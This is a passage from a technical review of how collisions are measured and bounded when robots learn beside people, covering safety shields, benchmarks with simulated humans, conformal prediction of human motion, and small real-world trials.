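The reward may also have put the unshielded arm at a disadvantage. The arm loses 1 point for every step without success, so it loses 10 points if it crashes at step 10 and 100 if it waits until the time limit. If the algorithm counts no rewards after an episode ends, crashing scores higher than waiting. The published pseudocode doesn't store whether an episode has ended, and this omission would remove the incentive to crash. Thumm and Althoff also tried a high collision penalty, which should have removed the incentive too, but it didn't improve training.

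Under the proof's assumptions, no safety-critical collisions should occur, so observing none mainly checks that the software meets those assumptions. The count alone would be weak evidence because, even if all 33 hours were independent, zero collisions would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a rate of one every 11 hours.

### The cup robot's collisions

For the cup task, Liu and colleagues used a longer recording of about 18,000 poses, which would be ten minutes of movement at 30 poses a second. Each training episode started at a random point in the recording. Over 2 million training steps, the robot had 9.2 ± 8.11 collisions.

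Converting this to an hourly rate requires knowing how long a step lasts. Liu and colleagues give a control rate of 30 steps a second for their tasks with a table and a shelf, but no separate rate for the cup task. If the cup task also ran at 30 steps a second, 2 million steps equal 18.5 hours, and the robot collided about once every two hours. At 60 steps a second, it would have collided about once an hour.

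The spread (8.11) is almost as large as the average (9.2 collisions). If every training run had the same risk and collisions were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3, the square root of 9.2. If 8.11 is the standard deviation between runs, some runs were much more dangerous than others, and a designer who trains the robot once could see far more than nine collisions.

Liu and colleagues didn't test an unprotected robot in the cup task, so the number of collisions ATACOM prevented there is unknown. They skipped the test to save computation and energy, since the alternatives to ATACOM had already done worse in simpler tasks. In one of those, a wheeled robot had to avoid another moving robot. In a video presentation of the study, they explain that the unprotected learner found its way to the target but didn't learn to avoid collisions despite a high penalty, because each collision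 ended the episode. Something similar happened to Thumm and Althoff's unshielded arm. The wheeled robot's result suggests that ATACOM prevented many collisions in the cup task too.

The trained policy was also far from perfect at the task. In a 10,000-step test, the cup ended up 14 cm from its target on average, and the robot spilled in 4 ± 3.16 episodes. If episodes were capped at 500 steps, as in the table and shelf tasks, the test had at least 20 episodes, so the robot spilled in at most about one in five.

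#### Why a method with a guarantee still collided

ATACOM's guarantee covers only the current moment, and only if the robot can make a safe movement. The robot had to avoid the table, the ground and its own body as well as the person, but Liu and colleagues don't break the collisions down by cause or say how many involved the person.

Some possible causes of a collision with the person are too small to explain it alone. The robot was supposed to stay 10 cm away, so contact means it lost the whole margin. The learned distance field has an average error of only about 5 mm. The time between control steps also matters little as long as the controller has the person's velocity. After a thirtieth of a second, a hand accelerating at 10 m/s² is only about half a centimetre from its predicted position.

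Gaps between the points on the arm where the controller checks the distance can cause larger errors, up to the whole margin if the points are 20 cm apart. The robot may also have been unable to escape, because the recorded person never slows down or gives way. A hand can follow the arm until the arm reaches the table or a joint limit, and ATACOM's compromise between conflicting constraints can then end in contact. Because the starting points are random, an episode could also begin with the person's hand already inside the margin. No controller can prevent that, so a designer should exclude such starts before counting collisions.

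If the count includes the robot's contact with the table or itself, fewer than nine collisions involved the person. But if the robot had to squeeze between the person and the table, the person's movement could also have caused a collision with the table.

### Which shared tasks a robot can learn

A single recording can't show whether a robot learns to work *with* someone. *Human-Robot Gym* therefore has eight tasks, each with its own recordings of people and the objects they handle. Thumm and colleagues trained a simulated arm on six of them, always with the shield switched on:

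| Task | Recordings | Did the robot learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position near a person | 12 | Yes |
| Pick up an object and place it | 12 | Yes |
| Lift something together | 9 | Partly |
| Hand an object to the person | 15 | Partly |
| Take an object from the person | 11 | No |
| Stack objects together | 8 | No |
| Hold an object for inspection | 8 | Not tested |
| Hold an object for hammering | 11 | Not tested |

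The robot mastered only the two tasks in which it does its own work beside the person. Thumm and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how complex the handling is and how much the person moves.

Help from a hand-written controller made a large difference in tasks that reward only success. In one version, the robot earned extra reward for actions close to those the controller would have chosen. In the pick-and-place task, this robot succeeded almost every time and did better than the controller. But the method needs a controller that can suggest an action at every step of training, and there is less need for learning if engineers can write one.

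The study reports success and reward but not collisions, and relies on the shield's proof for safety. It therefore shows how well a robot can learn under the shield. Thumm and Althoff's experiment shows what happens without the shield.

#### Making a recording wait

In a handover, a recorded person has to wait until the robot arrives. If the recording simply pauses, the person freezes, and if it loops, they jump. *Human-Robot Gym* instead moves the playback time gently back and forth. If the waiting phase starts at time $t_I$, the simulator shows the pose from time

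$$t_A = t_I + \sum_{i=1}^{D} v_i \sin\big((t - t_I)\,\omega_i\big)$$

until the robot has done its part. The simulator draws new amplitudes $v_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ for every episode. With a single sine wave of amplitude 0.5 seconds and a period of 4 seconds, an outstretched hand would drift back and forth through one second of the recording, at no more than 79% of its recorded speed.

This looks more natural than a frozen person, but the person still responds only to the robot's progress with the task. They wait the same way whether the gripper approaches slowly or swings past their face.

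#### The test on unseen movements

A policy could also memorize the recordings. Thumm and colleagues tested for this on the lifting task, which depends heavily on the person's movement. They split the nine recordings five ways, each time training on seven and testing on the other two, with five training runs per split. Success and reward were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings.

This is good evidence that the policy hadn't memorised particular recordings. However, the unseen recordings are of the same task as the others, so the test doesn't show how the robot would react if the person dropped their end or turned round to talk to someone.

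### What a replayed person can't do

All three studies replay the movements of people who don't know the robot is there, which can make the robot look more dangerous than it would be. In Thumm and Althoff's experiment, 10% of episodes ended with a person walking into a stationary arm. That rate is probably too high for attentive workers, who usually don't walk into an arm they can see.

Replaying recordings of people can also hide dangers, because a recording made without the robot can't show how people react to it. Some people flinch towards a robot. After a week beside one that always stops in time, a worker may start to reach past it.

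The problem is greater for a learning robot because its behaviour keeps changing. If it learns to go around the person on the left, the recording can't show whether the person would step to the right, stop working, or turn to look behind them. The policy therefore never learns which of its movements make people behave dangerously, or which make them give way.

The shield is much less sensitive to this problem than the policy, because its proof applies equally to startled and calm people unless they exceed the assumed top speed. A learned detour has no such guarantee and may work only for people who move like the one in the recording.

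A person can join the simulation through virtual reality, so that the robot trains with real human reactions. Thumm and colleagues mention simulators that allow this but consider them unsuitable for training a robot from scratch because the training takes too long. For Thumm and Althoff's full training run, someone would have to wear a headset for up to 33 hours, during which the arm would repeatedly seem to hit them.

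### Other simulated people

Older benchmarks contain even less human movement. According to Thumm and colleagues, the people in Assistive Gym and RCareWorld, two simulators for caregiving robots, mostly keep still or move slightly. In HandoverSim, a recorded hand picks up an object, presents it to the robot and then stays motionless. A still person is a reasonable model of someone being fed or washed, but a poor test of collision avoidance because the robot only has to stop.

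In two benchmarks from 2026, a simulated person interferes with the robot. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 tabletop tasks with animated people. In some tasks, the person reacts to the gripper's position. For example, when the robot is about to grasp a shoe, the person picks it up to inspect it, and the robot has to wait, then continue with the shoe in its new position. In others, the person does part of the job or works on something unrelated nearby.

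The robots in *HARP-Bench* did not learn by trial and error. They imitated successful demonstrations, and two of the four policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. None had a safety filter. Zhou and colleagues ran each policy 100 times per task, or 3,700 times in total, and also tested two hand-written controllers:

| Controller | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Time spent within 10 cm |
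|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (imitation) | 10% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy (imitation) | 9% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| π0 (vision-language-action) | 19% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| SmolVLA (vision-language-action) | 6% | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Hand-written, not told what the person is doing | 48% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Hand-written, told what the person is doing | 99% | 0% | 5.7% |

The last two rows show how much information about the person helps the robot. Both controllers use the same grasps and motion planner, but the better one is also given the person's pose, when their action starts and ends, and what the robot should do next. The tasks can therefore be done without a collision. Even with this controller, the robot spends 5.7% of its time within 10 cm of the person, so a strict 10 cm margin would interfere with some tasks.

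*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the cup robot's) uses a generative model to produce human movement from text descriptions. Software and a manual check reduced 2,000 recordings of human and robot motion to 786, covering 13 tasks. The best robot policies succeeded in about half of the episodes when the person gave instructions or worked with the robot. When the person intruded, all three policies succeeded in only 10% of episodes, often failing because they carried on with their original plan.

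Every policy in *HRIBench* faces the same schedule of disturbances. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the intruder doesn't respond to the robot, even by moving back when the arm comes too close. In *HARP-Bench*, the gripper's position can trigger an action, which then follows a script. Zhou and colleagues leave the simulation of people who continuously adapt to the robot for future work. The *HRIBench* paper states that the benchmark is not a real-world safety evaluation.

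### Humanoids and imperfect sensing

*SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for safety filters on humanoid robots. It simulates a Unitree G1 humanoid that has to reach targets with its hands and sometimes also walk to a position. The obstacles are 10 or 50 floating spheres, which either stay in place or drift at random. A sphere can stand in for a hand, but it isn't attached to an arm and doesn't move with a purpose. The benchmark's own controllers don't learn, though users can plug in a learned policy.

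*SPARK* doesn't count collisions. It gives each time step a score of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta d^2}{0.0002}\right),$$

where $\Delta d$ is how far, in metres, the robot has violated the required distance to an obstacle, and then averages over all steps. A step without a violation scores 1. A violation of 1 cm scores 0.61 and one of 2 cm only 0.14. The average therefore mixes how often the robot gets too close with how close it gets. It does give a lower limit on how often, because a step can lose at most one point. With a score of 0.53, the robot must have been too close in at least 47% of steps.

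This was the best score any of the five filters achieved with the robot's base fixed and ten moving spheres around it. With 50 spheres, the best score was 0.42. When the robot could also move its base, the best scores were 0.94 and 0.90. The tasks also differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that being able to move away matters a great deal around moving obstacles.

Sun and colleagues also report that the control barrier function scored 0.37 on the mobile robot with ten moving spheres and 0.90 with 50. This is strange because more obstacles should make the task harder, so single scores of this kind deserve caution.

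#### When the sensors are wrong

In most of these simulations, the robot's safeguard receives the exact position of everything. *Human-Robot Gym* can add bounded noise and delays to its measurements, but users have to switch them on. The policies in *HARP-Bench* have to work from camera images, although its sensing is also simplified.

Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested what happens when this knowledge is wrong. In one *SPARK* task with stationary obstacles, they left the simulated world unchanged but gave the safety filters distances that were noisy or up to ten time steps old. Noise sharply increased collisions for the potential field method, which pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles. The same method had the fewest collisions when distances were delayed, so a filter that copes well with one kind of sensor error can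 be a bad choice for another.

They also varied the number of obstacles and counted the time steps in which the robot was touching one:

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode algorithm | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Potential field method | 0 | 258 | 646 |

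Four of the filters look equally safe with five obstacles, but with 30, one of them spends almost seven times as long in contact as another. Three filters did better with 30 obstacles than with 15. This may be chance, because Ghosh and colleagues could do only a few runs, each of which took hours. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers a single task.

The obstacles in this test stood still, so a delay mattered only because the robot was moving. A delay would matter more near a person, who would also be moving.

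### Comparing the counts

| Study | Simulated person | Safeguard | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff | One recording, shifted in place and time | None | Contact while the robot moves | About 20% of episodes with random goals |
| Thumm and Althoff | The same | Shield | Contact while the robot moves | None |
| Liu and colleagues | About 18,000 recorded poses | ATACOM | Collisions, possibly including the table and the robot itself | 9.2 ± 8.11 in 2 million steps |
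| Thumm and colleagues | 8 to 15 recordings per task, with waiting phases | Shield | Task success | Two of six tasks learned, no collision count |
| Zhou and colleagues | Scripted, sometimes triggered by the gripper | None | Any contact with the person | 10% to 21% of episodes for learned policies |
| *HRIBench* | Generated movement, fixed disturbances | None | Combined score for safety and recovery | 0.72 to 0.74 out of 1 with an intruder |
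| Sun and colleagues | Moving spheres | Five filters | How often and how far the robot gets too close | Best scores from 0.42 to 0.94 out of 1 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Stationary spheres | Five filters | Time steps in contact | 0 to 646 steps |

Only the first three rows show collisions during learning. *HARP-Bench* and *HRIBench* tested policies after training, and the two *SPARK* studies tested controllers that don't learn.

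The definition of a collision can greatly change the result. Thumm and Althoff don't count it as a safety-critical collision when a person walks into the stopped arm, but *HARP-Bench* counts any contact. By that definition, the shielded arm would have had a collision in about 10% of episodes with random goals, the same rate as the ACT policy, which has no safeguard. The difference matters for injury because when a person bumps into a stationary arm, all the speed comes from the person.

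The studies also count collisions in different units. One long contact counts as one collision when episodes are counted, but it can add hundreds of steps to Ghosh and colleagues' total. Episode counts also depend on how long an episode lasts, which is typically between 4 and 30 seconds in *HARP-Bench* and up to 20 seconds in Thumm and Althoff's experiment. An hourly rate, like the one for Kiemel and colleagues' policies, would avoid this.

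A low collision rate can also mean that the robot hardly does anything. ACT had the fewest collisions of the four learned policies in *HARP-Bench*, but it completed only one task in ten. The hand-written controller that received no information about the person collided almost three times as often but completed almost five times as many tasks, so it had about 0.6 collisions per completed task, compared with 1.0 for ACT.

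## Failure rates estimated from recorded human movement

Someone counting collisions would have to run a robot for about three million hours without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Thumm and Althoff's full training run lasted 33 hours. Thumm, Frei and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate from recordings of people. They measure how often a forecast of someone's movement is wrong, then simulate how often a wrong forecast leads to a collision.

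The forecast also replaces the shield's assumption that any part of the body may move at 2 m/s in any direction. For example, it can use recordings to estimate how far a hand that has been turning a screwdriver is likely to move in the next 0.2 seconds.

### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* measures a forecaster's errors on data not used in training, then draws a region around each new forecast large enough to cover most such errors.

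Suppose a network forecasts where a wrist will be in 0.2 seconds, and engineers have 99 held-out movements.

1. They run the network on each movement and measure the distance between the forecast and the wrist's actual position.
2. They sort the 99 errors by size. For 90% confidence, they pick number $\lceil 0.9 \times (99 + 1) \rceil = 90$. Say this error is 12 cm.
3. They draw a sphere with a radius of 12 cm around every new forecast.

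If the new movement is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the wrist is inside the sphere. This holds even if the network forecasts poorly, but the sphere is then larger. At 2 m/s, a hand could cover 40 cm in the same time, and a sphere of that radius has 37 times the volume of the one based on the network's forecasts.

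Old and new movements are of the same kind, or *exchangeable*, if shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

A fixed radius wastes space when the forecast is easy and is too small when it is hard. Thumm and colleagues therefore divide each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty:

$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the joint's true position, $\hat p$ is the forecast, and $C$ is the covariance matrix the network predicts with it. The denominator is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. If the chosen score is 4, the sphere has a radius of 8 cm when this standard deviation is 2 cm, and 24 cm when it is 6 cm.

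For 99.99% confidence, the method needs at least 9,999 held-out examples. With exactly that many, the largest score among them determines the radius, so the radius can depend on a single unusual recording.

### From camera images to spheres

In Thumm and colleagues' system, two cameras film the person at 25 frames per second. A neural network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software then combines the two views to locate the joints in space.

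Small errors in the images can become large errors in depth. With two parallel cameras 50 cm apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2-pixel error in a wrist's horizontal offset between the two images shifts the estimated distance by 3.6 cm at 3 m and by 14 cm at 6 m. The system passes this uncertainty on to the forecaster, so a poorly visible wrist should get a larger sphere.

A second network takes the last 50 poses (two seconds) and forecasts the next ten (0.4 seconds). Calibration at 99.99% gives each joint its own threshold at each of the ten steps, or 130 thresholds in total. The software joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules, adds the thickness of the limb, and passes them to the shield in place of the usual worst-case capsules. The 2 m/s assumption still applies between forecast steps, when the spheres grow at that speed by up to 8 cm.

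The network's forecasts are mediocre. Even when it received the true past poses, it was off by 69 mm on average after 0.4 seconds. The best earlier method in the comparison was off by 57 mm, and assuming that the person stays still gave an error of 88 mm. Thumm and colleagues attribute the gap between their network and the earlier methods to forecasting only 13 joints, while those methods usually forecast 22.

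### How much space the forecast saves

The recordings came from Human3.6M, a collection of indoor motion capture. Five people's movements served for training, half of a sixth person's for calibration and a seventh person's for the test. These are the main results:

| Method | Joint positions missed | Median volume of a sphere | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Dangerous contacts in simulation | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
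|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed of 2 m/s | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated forecast | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated forecast, single threshold | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Forecast without calibration | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

The worst-case speed model needs a volume of 0.686 m³, 7.6 times the 0.090 m³ needed by the calibrated forecast. The gain in distance is smaller, because spheres of these volumes have radii of 55 cm and 28 cm. The robot can typically come about 27 cm closer with the calibrated forecast.

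The gain is only in space, though. The worst-case model misses far fewer joint positions and has a failure bound about six times lower.

Calibration makes a large difference. The uncalibrated version assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, so a radius of 4.6 standard deviations should miss 0.01% of positions. The radius missed 68 times as many, and this version's bound corresponds to a dangerous failure every 62 hours.

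The single-threshold version is calibrated so that all 130 spheres hold at once. It has a smaller median volume and a lower failure bound than the worst-case model. But its largest spheres are bigger than any in the worst-case model, with radii above 1.1 m in 5% of cases.

### How the hourly figure is built

A dangerous failure, $D$, is a contact in a situation that the shield had verified as safe. Under the shield's other assumptions, this can happen only after a prediction failure, $F$, in which at least one joint leaves its sphere. The rate per hour is therefore

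$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = N_h \, P(F) \, P(D \mid F).$$

The shield checks the robot's motion every 4 ms, so $N_h = 3600/0.004 = 900{,}000$.

Thumm and colleagues give $P(F)$ as 1.3%, which is higher than the 0.016% for a single position because each forecast has 130 chances to fail. Consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so their errors are far from independent. The researchers therefore calculate the uncertainty in $P(F)$ from a smaller effective number of forecasts.

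For $P(D \mid F)$, they took the failed forecasts and replayed them at random positions and orientations within 10 m of a simulated arm, each time at a random moment of a recorded pick-and-place motion. In $2.65 \times 10^{11}$ placements, the arm made four dangerous contacts. Four events could be an unusually lucky result, so the calculation uses the highest rate that is still compatible with them at the chosen confidence. This is the rate that would produce about 21.5 contacts on average, or $8.1 \times 10^{-11}$ per placement. Multiplying the three factors gives

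$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1 \times 10^{-11} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The 1.3% value reproduces the published result, so it is presumably already an upper limit. The same calculation gives $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the worst-case speed model, slightly below the published figure. The combined confidence is 99.999%.

At these rates, up to about three checks a second rely on a wrong forecast. Nearly all of these errors are harmless because the person is far from the arm. The formula also counts every 4 ms check as a separate chance of failure, although neighbouring checks can lead to the same collision, which makes the result more conservative.

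When a method has no contacts, its bound depends partly on how long the simulation ran. Ten times as many placements without a contact would make the bound ten times lower. The order of the two lowest bounds in the table therefore reflects the methods' prediction failures, not a measured difference in collisions.

### How far to trust it

The simulation's many placements all come from 436 failed forecasts of one person's movements, each repeated about 600 million times. They give a precise estimate of how often those errors would matter near that particular arm, but no information about how other people move. The 99.999% confidence doesn't account for differences between people.

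The calibration data came from one person, and on the test person the spheres missed 0.016% of positions instead of the intended 0.01%. The rate could be much further off for someone with a limp or a very different way of working. Thumm and colleagues want to repeat the estimate with a larger and more varied group of people.

The result also depends on how often a person is near the robot. In the simulation, the person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the failure rate rises in proportion to this time, the bound exceeds the range for performance level d at 2.4 minutes per hour. With a person in the path half the time, the bound would be about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The version with a single threshold would stay below $10^{-6}$ even with a person in the path for the whole hour, so it is the better choice for close work, despite its larger spheres.

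The system has a single channel, with no redundant hardware to take over after a fault. This is one reason Thumm and colleagues call the low failure rate necessary but not sufficient for certification. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it can't yet handle a second person who walks in.

The median time to process an image was 66 ms on a powerful computer. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm in that time. The forecast can compensate for a known delay, but a safety function needs a guaranteed maximum delay, and the researchers leave that guarantee to future work.

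They also ran the system on a real arm, which stopped before the operator could reach it in every case they tested, but they don't say how many cases they tested. The hourly bound doesn't apply to this test because the test used one depth camera, whereas the recordings used two ordinary cameras.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction gives no guarantee in situations unlike the calibration data. In such situations, the network's error can grow faster than its uncertainty estimate, which leaves the sphere too small.

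Thumm and colleagues add two monitors, one for the images and one for the sequence of poses. Each scores how much an input differs from the training data. The researchers set thresholds on these scores so that the monitors reject about 10% of the calibration data. Simply discarding the rejected inputs would be impractical because the forecaster needs 50 valid poses in a row. Even if the image monitor rejected only 5% of poses, each independently of the others, all 50 would be valid just $0.95^{50} = 7.7\%$ of the time.

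The system therefore fills each gap with the pose it had forecast for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it keeps using the old forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds. On the test recordings, this reduced the share of unusable pose sequences from 16.6% to 12.6%, while the average error rose by 1.9%.

Reusing an old forecast keeps the robot moving, but when a person does something surprising, the system may briefly predict that they carried on as expected. The 99.99% calibration doesn't cover reused forecasts, though Thumm and colleagues argue that an old forecast is more likely to resemble the calibration data than an unfamiliar input is. A more cautious design would let the spheres grow at 2 m/s from the last reliable pose until the cameras recover.

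It's also doubtful that the monitors catch the inputs that matter. They did very well in tests, but the image monitor only had to tell people from pictures of tigers, and the motion monitor only had to recognise sequences in shuffled order. Someone crouching behind a box is a much harder case. Filtering out unfamiliar inputs removed only two of the 436 prediction failures, while rejecting a tenth of the inputs at random would have removed about 44. Almost all the dangerous errors in this data therefore came from movements that looked normal.

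### How fast people really move

Thumm and colleagues left out movements faster than 2 m/s. How much this matters depends on how often people move that fast and what they are doing at the time.

The limit comes from ISO 13855. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but states that other kinds of approach can be faster. It applies only to people aged 14 and over. Neither this edition nor the one that Thumm and colleagues used, ISO (2010), considers running, jumping or falling.

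Calm reaching is far slower than 2 m/s. In the robot-supported reaching task of *Feedback Type May Change the EMG Pattern and Kinematics*, average peak hand speeds were between 0.19 and 0.26 m/s. Healthy adults who reached freely in *NeglectARm3D* averaged 0.10 m/s. At 0.26 m/s, a hand moves 6 cm in the 0.225 seconds that a robot arm takes to brake. The worst-case model allows for 45 cm, and a forecast can recover the difference. However, neither task involved a quick grab for a falling part.

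Being startled seems to make people move sooner but not faster. In *Startle Auditory Stimuli Enhance the Performance of Fast Dynamic Contractions*, people pushed a barbell up as fast as they could after a signal. The bar's peak speed was practically the same with a startlingly loud sound (1.76 m/s) as with a normal one (1.73 m/s), but it started to move 48 ms earlier. An empty hand can probably go faster than a loaded barbell, so 2 m/s leaves little margin for a deliberate fast movement. The participants also knew which way they would push, whereas a startled worker may jerk in any direction, which is hard to forecast at any speed.

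Falls clearly exceed the limit. Shishov, Elabd and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Kinovea software in estimating body segment movements during falls*, used motion capture to record 36 falls by three young adults onto gym mats. On average, the head reached 3.04 m/s vertically and 2.26 m/s horizontally. The peak horizontal speed in the direction of the fall, averaged over all tracked body parts, was between 1.7 and 2.1 m/s. Speeds vary more in real falls. *Impact forces in backward falls* reconstructed five from video, and the pelvis exceeded 2 m/s in only one, at 3.03 m/s. *Head Impact Location, Speed and Angle from Falls and Trips* used computer simulations of workplace trips and found that the head hit the ground at 3.5 ± 1.3 m/s.

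So the removed data would include many falls and stumbles, when people have the least control over where they end up. Even if these events are rare, they could account for most of the total risk. Suppose someone stumbles near the arm once in 1,000 hours, and one stumble in 1,000 ends in a dangerous contact. Those contacts alone would add $10^{-6}$ failures per hour, which is more than the published bound on the total.

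The worst-case proof has the same weakness, but a designer can fix it by assuming that people move faster. For the fast-moving arm in the earlier braking example, raising the assumed speed from 2 to 3 m/s increases the required separation from 63 to 86 cm. Fixing a forecaster would require enough recordings of people stumbling beside robots to calibrate it.

### Other calibrated forecasts

Most other forecasters aim for much lower confidence. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) adds calibrated 95% intervals to a fast motion forecaster and tests them on eight datasets, three of them from settings with people and robots. Its probability estimates were the best of the methods compared on every dataset. But a 95% interval misses one coordinate in 20, 500 times the miss rate that Thumm and colleagues aimed for. The calibration also used 512 short recordings per dataset, far too few to calibrate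 99.99% intervals.

*SPARC* also produces a warning signal for unusual movements. On Human3.6M, the 10% of cases with the strongest signal had errors 1.79 times the average. The signal is useful for deciding when to slow down, but Hossain and colleagues give no guarantee for it. They also note that the intervals lose their formal guarantee when the data shift or depend on each other over time.

Video frames are normally dependent over time, since each closely resembles the one before. *CUPS* (2024), which estimates a person's pose and body shape from ordinary video, therefore uses a version of conformal prediction that doesn't need exchangeable data.

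A conformal guarantee in *latent space*, the internal code that a network learns for poses, doesn't necessarily hold in physical space, where collisions happen. In *Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting via Invertible Networks*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) forecast movement in latent space and checked that the uncertainties were well calibrated. Thumm and colleagues cite a separate latent-space method that aimed to cover 95% of poses on Human3.6M but covered only 79.3%.

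#### When the robot changes what people do

Human3.6M contains no robot, so, like the recordings replayed in simulation, it doesn't show how people react to one. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that when a robot in a crowd changes its plan, people walk differently, which breaks a guarantee based on fixed regions calculated beforehand.

A calibrated forecast is valid only for the robot behaviour it was calibrated with, and a robot that is still learning changes its behaviour with every update. The forecast therefore suits a robot with a frozen policy much better than one that is exploring, a limitation the worst-case proof does not share.

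One remedy is to keep recalibrating while the robot works, but the guarantee then holds only on average in the long run, after a long warm-up with real people. The crowd-navigation method avoids the warm-up by simulating how people would respond to each new plan, recalculating the regions and adjusting the plan to fit. Its guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the simulated people behave like real ones.

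## Trials and accident records with real people

After training the cup robot in simulation, Liu and colleagues tested it beside a real person. The person looked at a phone, as instructed, and reached for an object while the TIAGo++ carried a cup to its target. The cup held granulated sugar instead of water, and motion-capture cameras tracked the person. In 25 trials with different human movements, the robot never touched the person and spilled once, a success rate of 96%. Its smallest distance from the person averaged 18.5 cm, with a spread of 2.1 cm.

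The robot had finished learning before the trial with a real person. The trial therefore tested a trained policy, with ATACOM still restricting every action, and doesn't show whether the robot could have explored safely beside a real person. The conditions were also close to those in training, because the simulated person had ignored the robot too.

Liu and colleagues write that the robot fails a small share of tasks "to ensure 100% safety". It had no collisions in 25 trials, but with so few trials, the true collision rate could be well above zero.

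### What 25 trials can show

Suppose the robot hits the person with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest collision rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate per trial |
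|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 360 | 0.83% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

After 25 trials without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about 11%. A robot that hits someone in one trial out of ten would still complete 25 trials without a collision 7% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, Liu and colleagues would have needed 2,995 trials without a collision, or about 50 hours of testing at one trial a minute. If one collision had occurred, they would have needed about 4,700 trials.

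The trial was also short compared with the training. In a separate test with a shelf, the robot had at most 16.7 seconds to reach each target. If the same limit applied to the cup task, all 25 trials lasted no more than seven minutes in total. During simulated training, the robot collided about once every two hours (assuming 30 steps a second). A real robot with that collision rate would get through seven minutes without a collision 94% of the time, so the trial was too short to reveal even that rate.

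The measured distances are more informative than the collision count. On average, the robot stayed 8.5 cm outside its 10 cm margin, four times the standard deviation between trials. If the smallest distances followed a normal distribution, the robot would enter the margin in fewer than one trial in 30,000. But 25 values are too few to show that the distribution stays normal that far from the average. A serious failure would also probably have a cause that didn't occur in the trials, such as the cameras losing track of an arm just when the robot has no room to retreat.

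The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and if one person did all 25 trials, the results are little evidence about anyone else. Larger trials have the same problem. In 360 handovers with ContactRL, the force always stayed below 10 N, which gives a limit of 0.83% per handover if all of them were independent. But only 12 people took part. If a high force depended entirely on the person, there would be just 12 independent observations, and the robot could exceed 10 N with up to 22% of people. The right limit is probably somewhere between these two.

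Nobody can calculate such a limit for the real-arm test of the camera-based shield, because the number of cases is unknown.

### Handovers

Gu and colleagues criticised earlier research on learned collaboration for relying on simplified scenarios. For example, the developers of a robot that learned to help with packaging never tested the trained policy in the real world or with new people. More recent studies include new people, but usually only a few, and most measure how well the robot does its task.

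In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023), six people handed objects to a robot arm with a learned policy. According to *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), a longer account of this research, each person handed over ten objects. The robot's grasps failed less often than simulation would suggest, because people often adjusted the object at the last moment so that the gripper could take it, which the simulated people never did. The success rate therefore partly measures how much the participants helped. Helping can also be risky, since it may bring someone's fingers closer to a gripper that is about to close.

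*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) removed most of this help by blindfolding its 12 participants, which made it a stricter test of whether a robot lets go of an object at the right moment. The robot handed each of 30 objects to four different people, using an overhead depth camera to find the receiving hand. But participants knew which object was coming and when the trial began, so the study didn't test handovers to people who weren't expecting one.

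*GenH2R* (2024), also with six participants, counted a handover as a failure if the robot hit the person's hand, dropped the object or took longer than 13 seconds. The resulting success rate makes policies easy to compare, but it doesn't measure safety on its own, because a robot that only drops objects can score the same as one that only hits hands.

*Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) compared two handover methods by whether people could use the object immediately. A legged robot with an arm brought 12 people a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush, with 60 handovers per method. The trial didn't measure danger, although some of these objects could injure someone. Even if none of the 120 handovers caused an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 2.5%, which would be unacceptable for a robot that hands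 people tools many times a day.

### Learning from people during dressing

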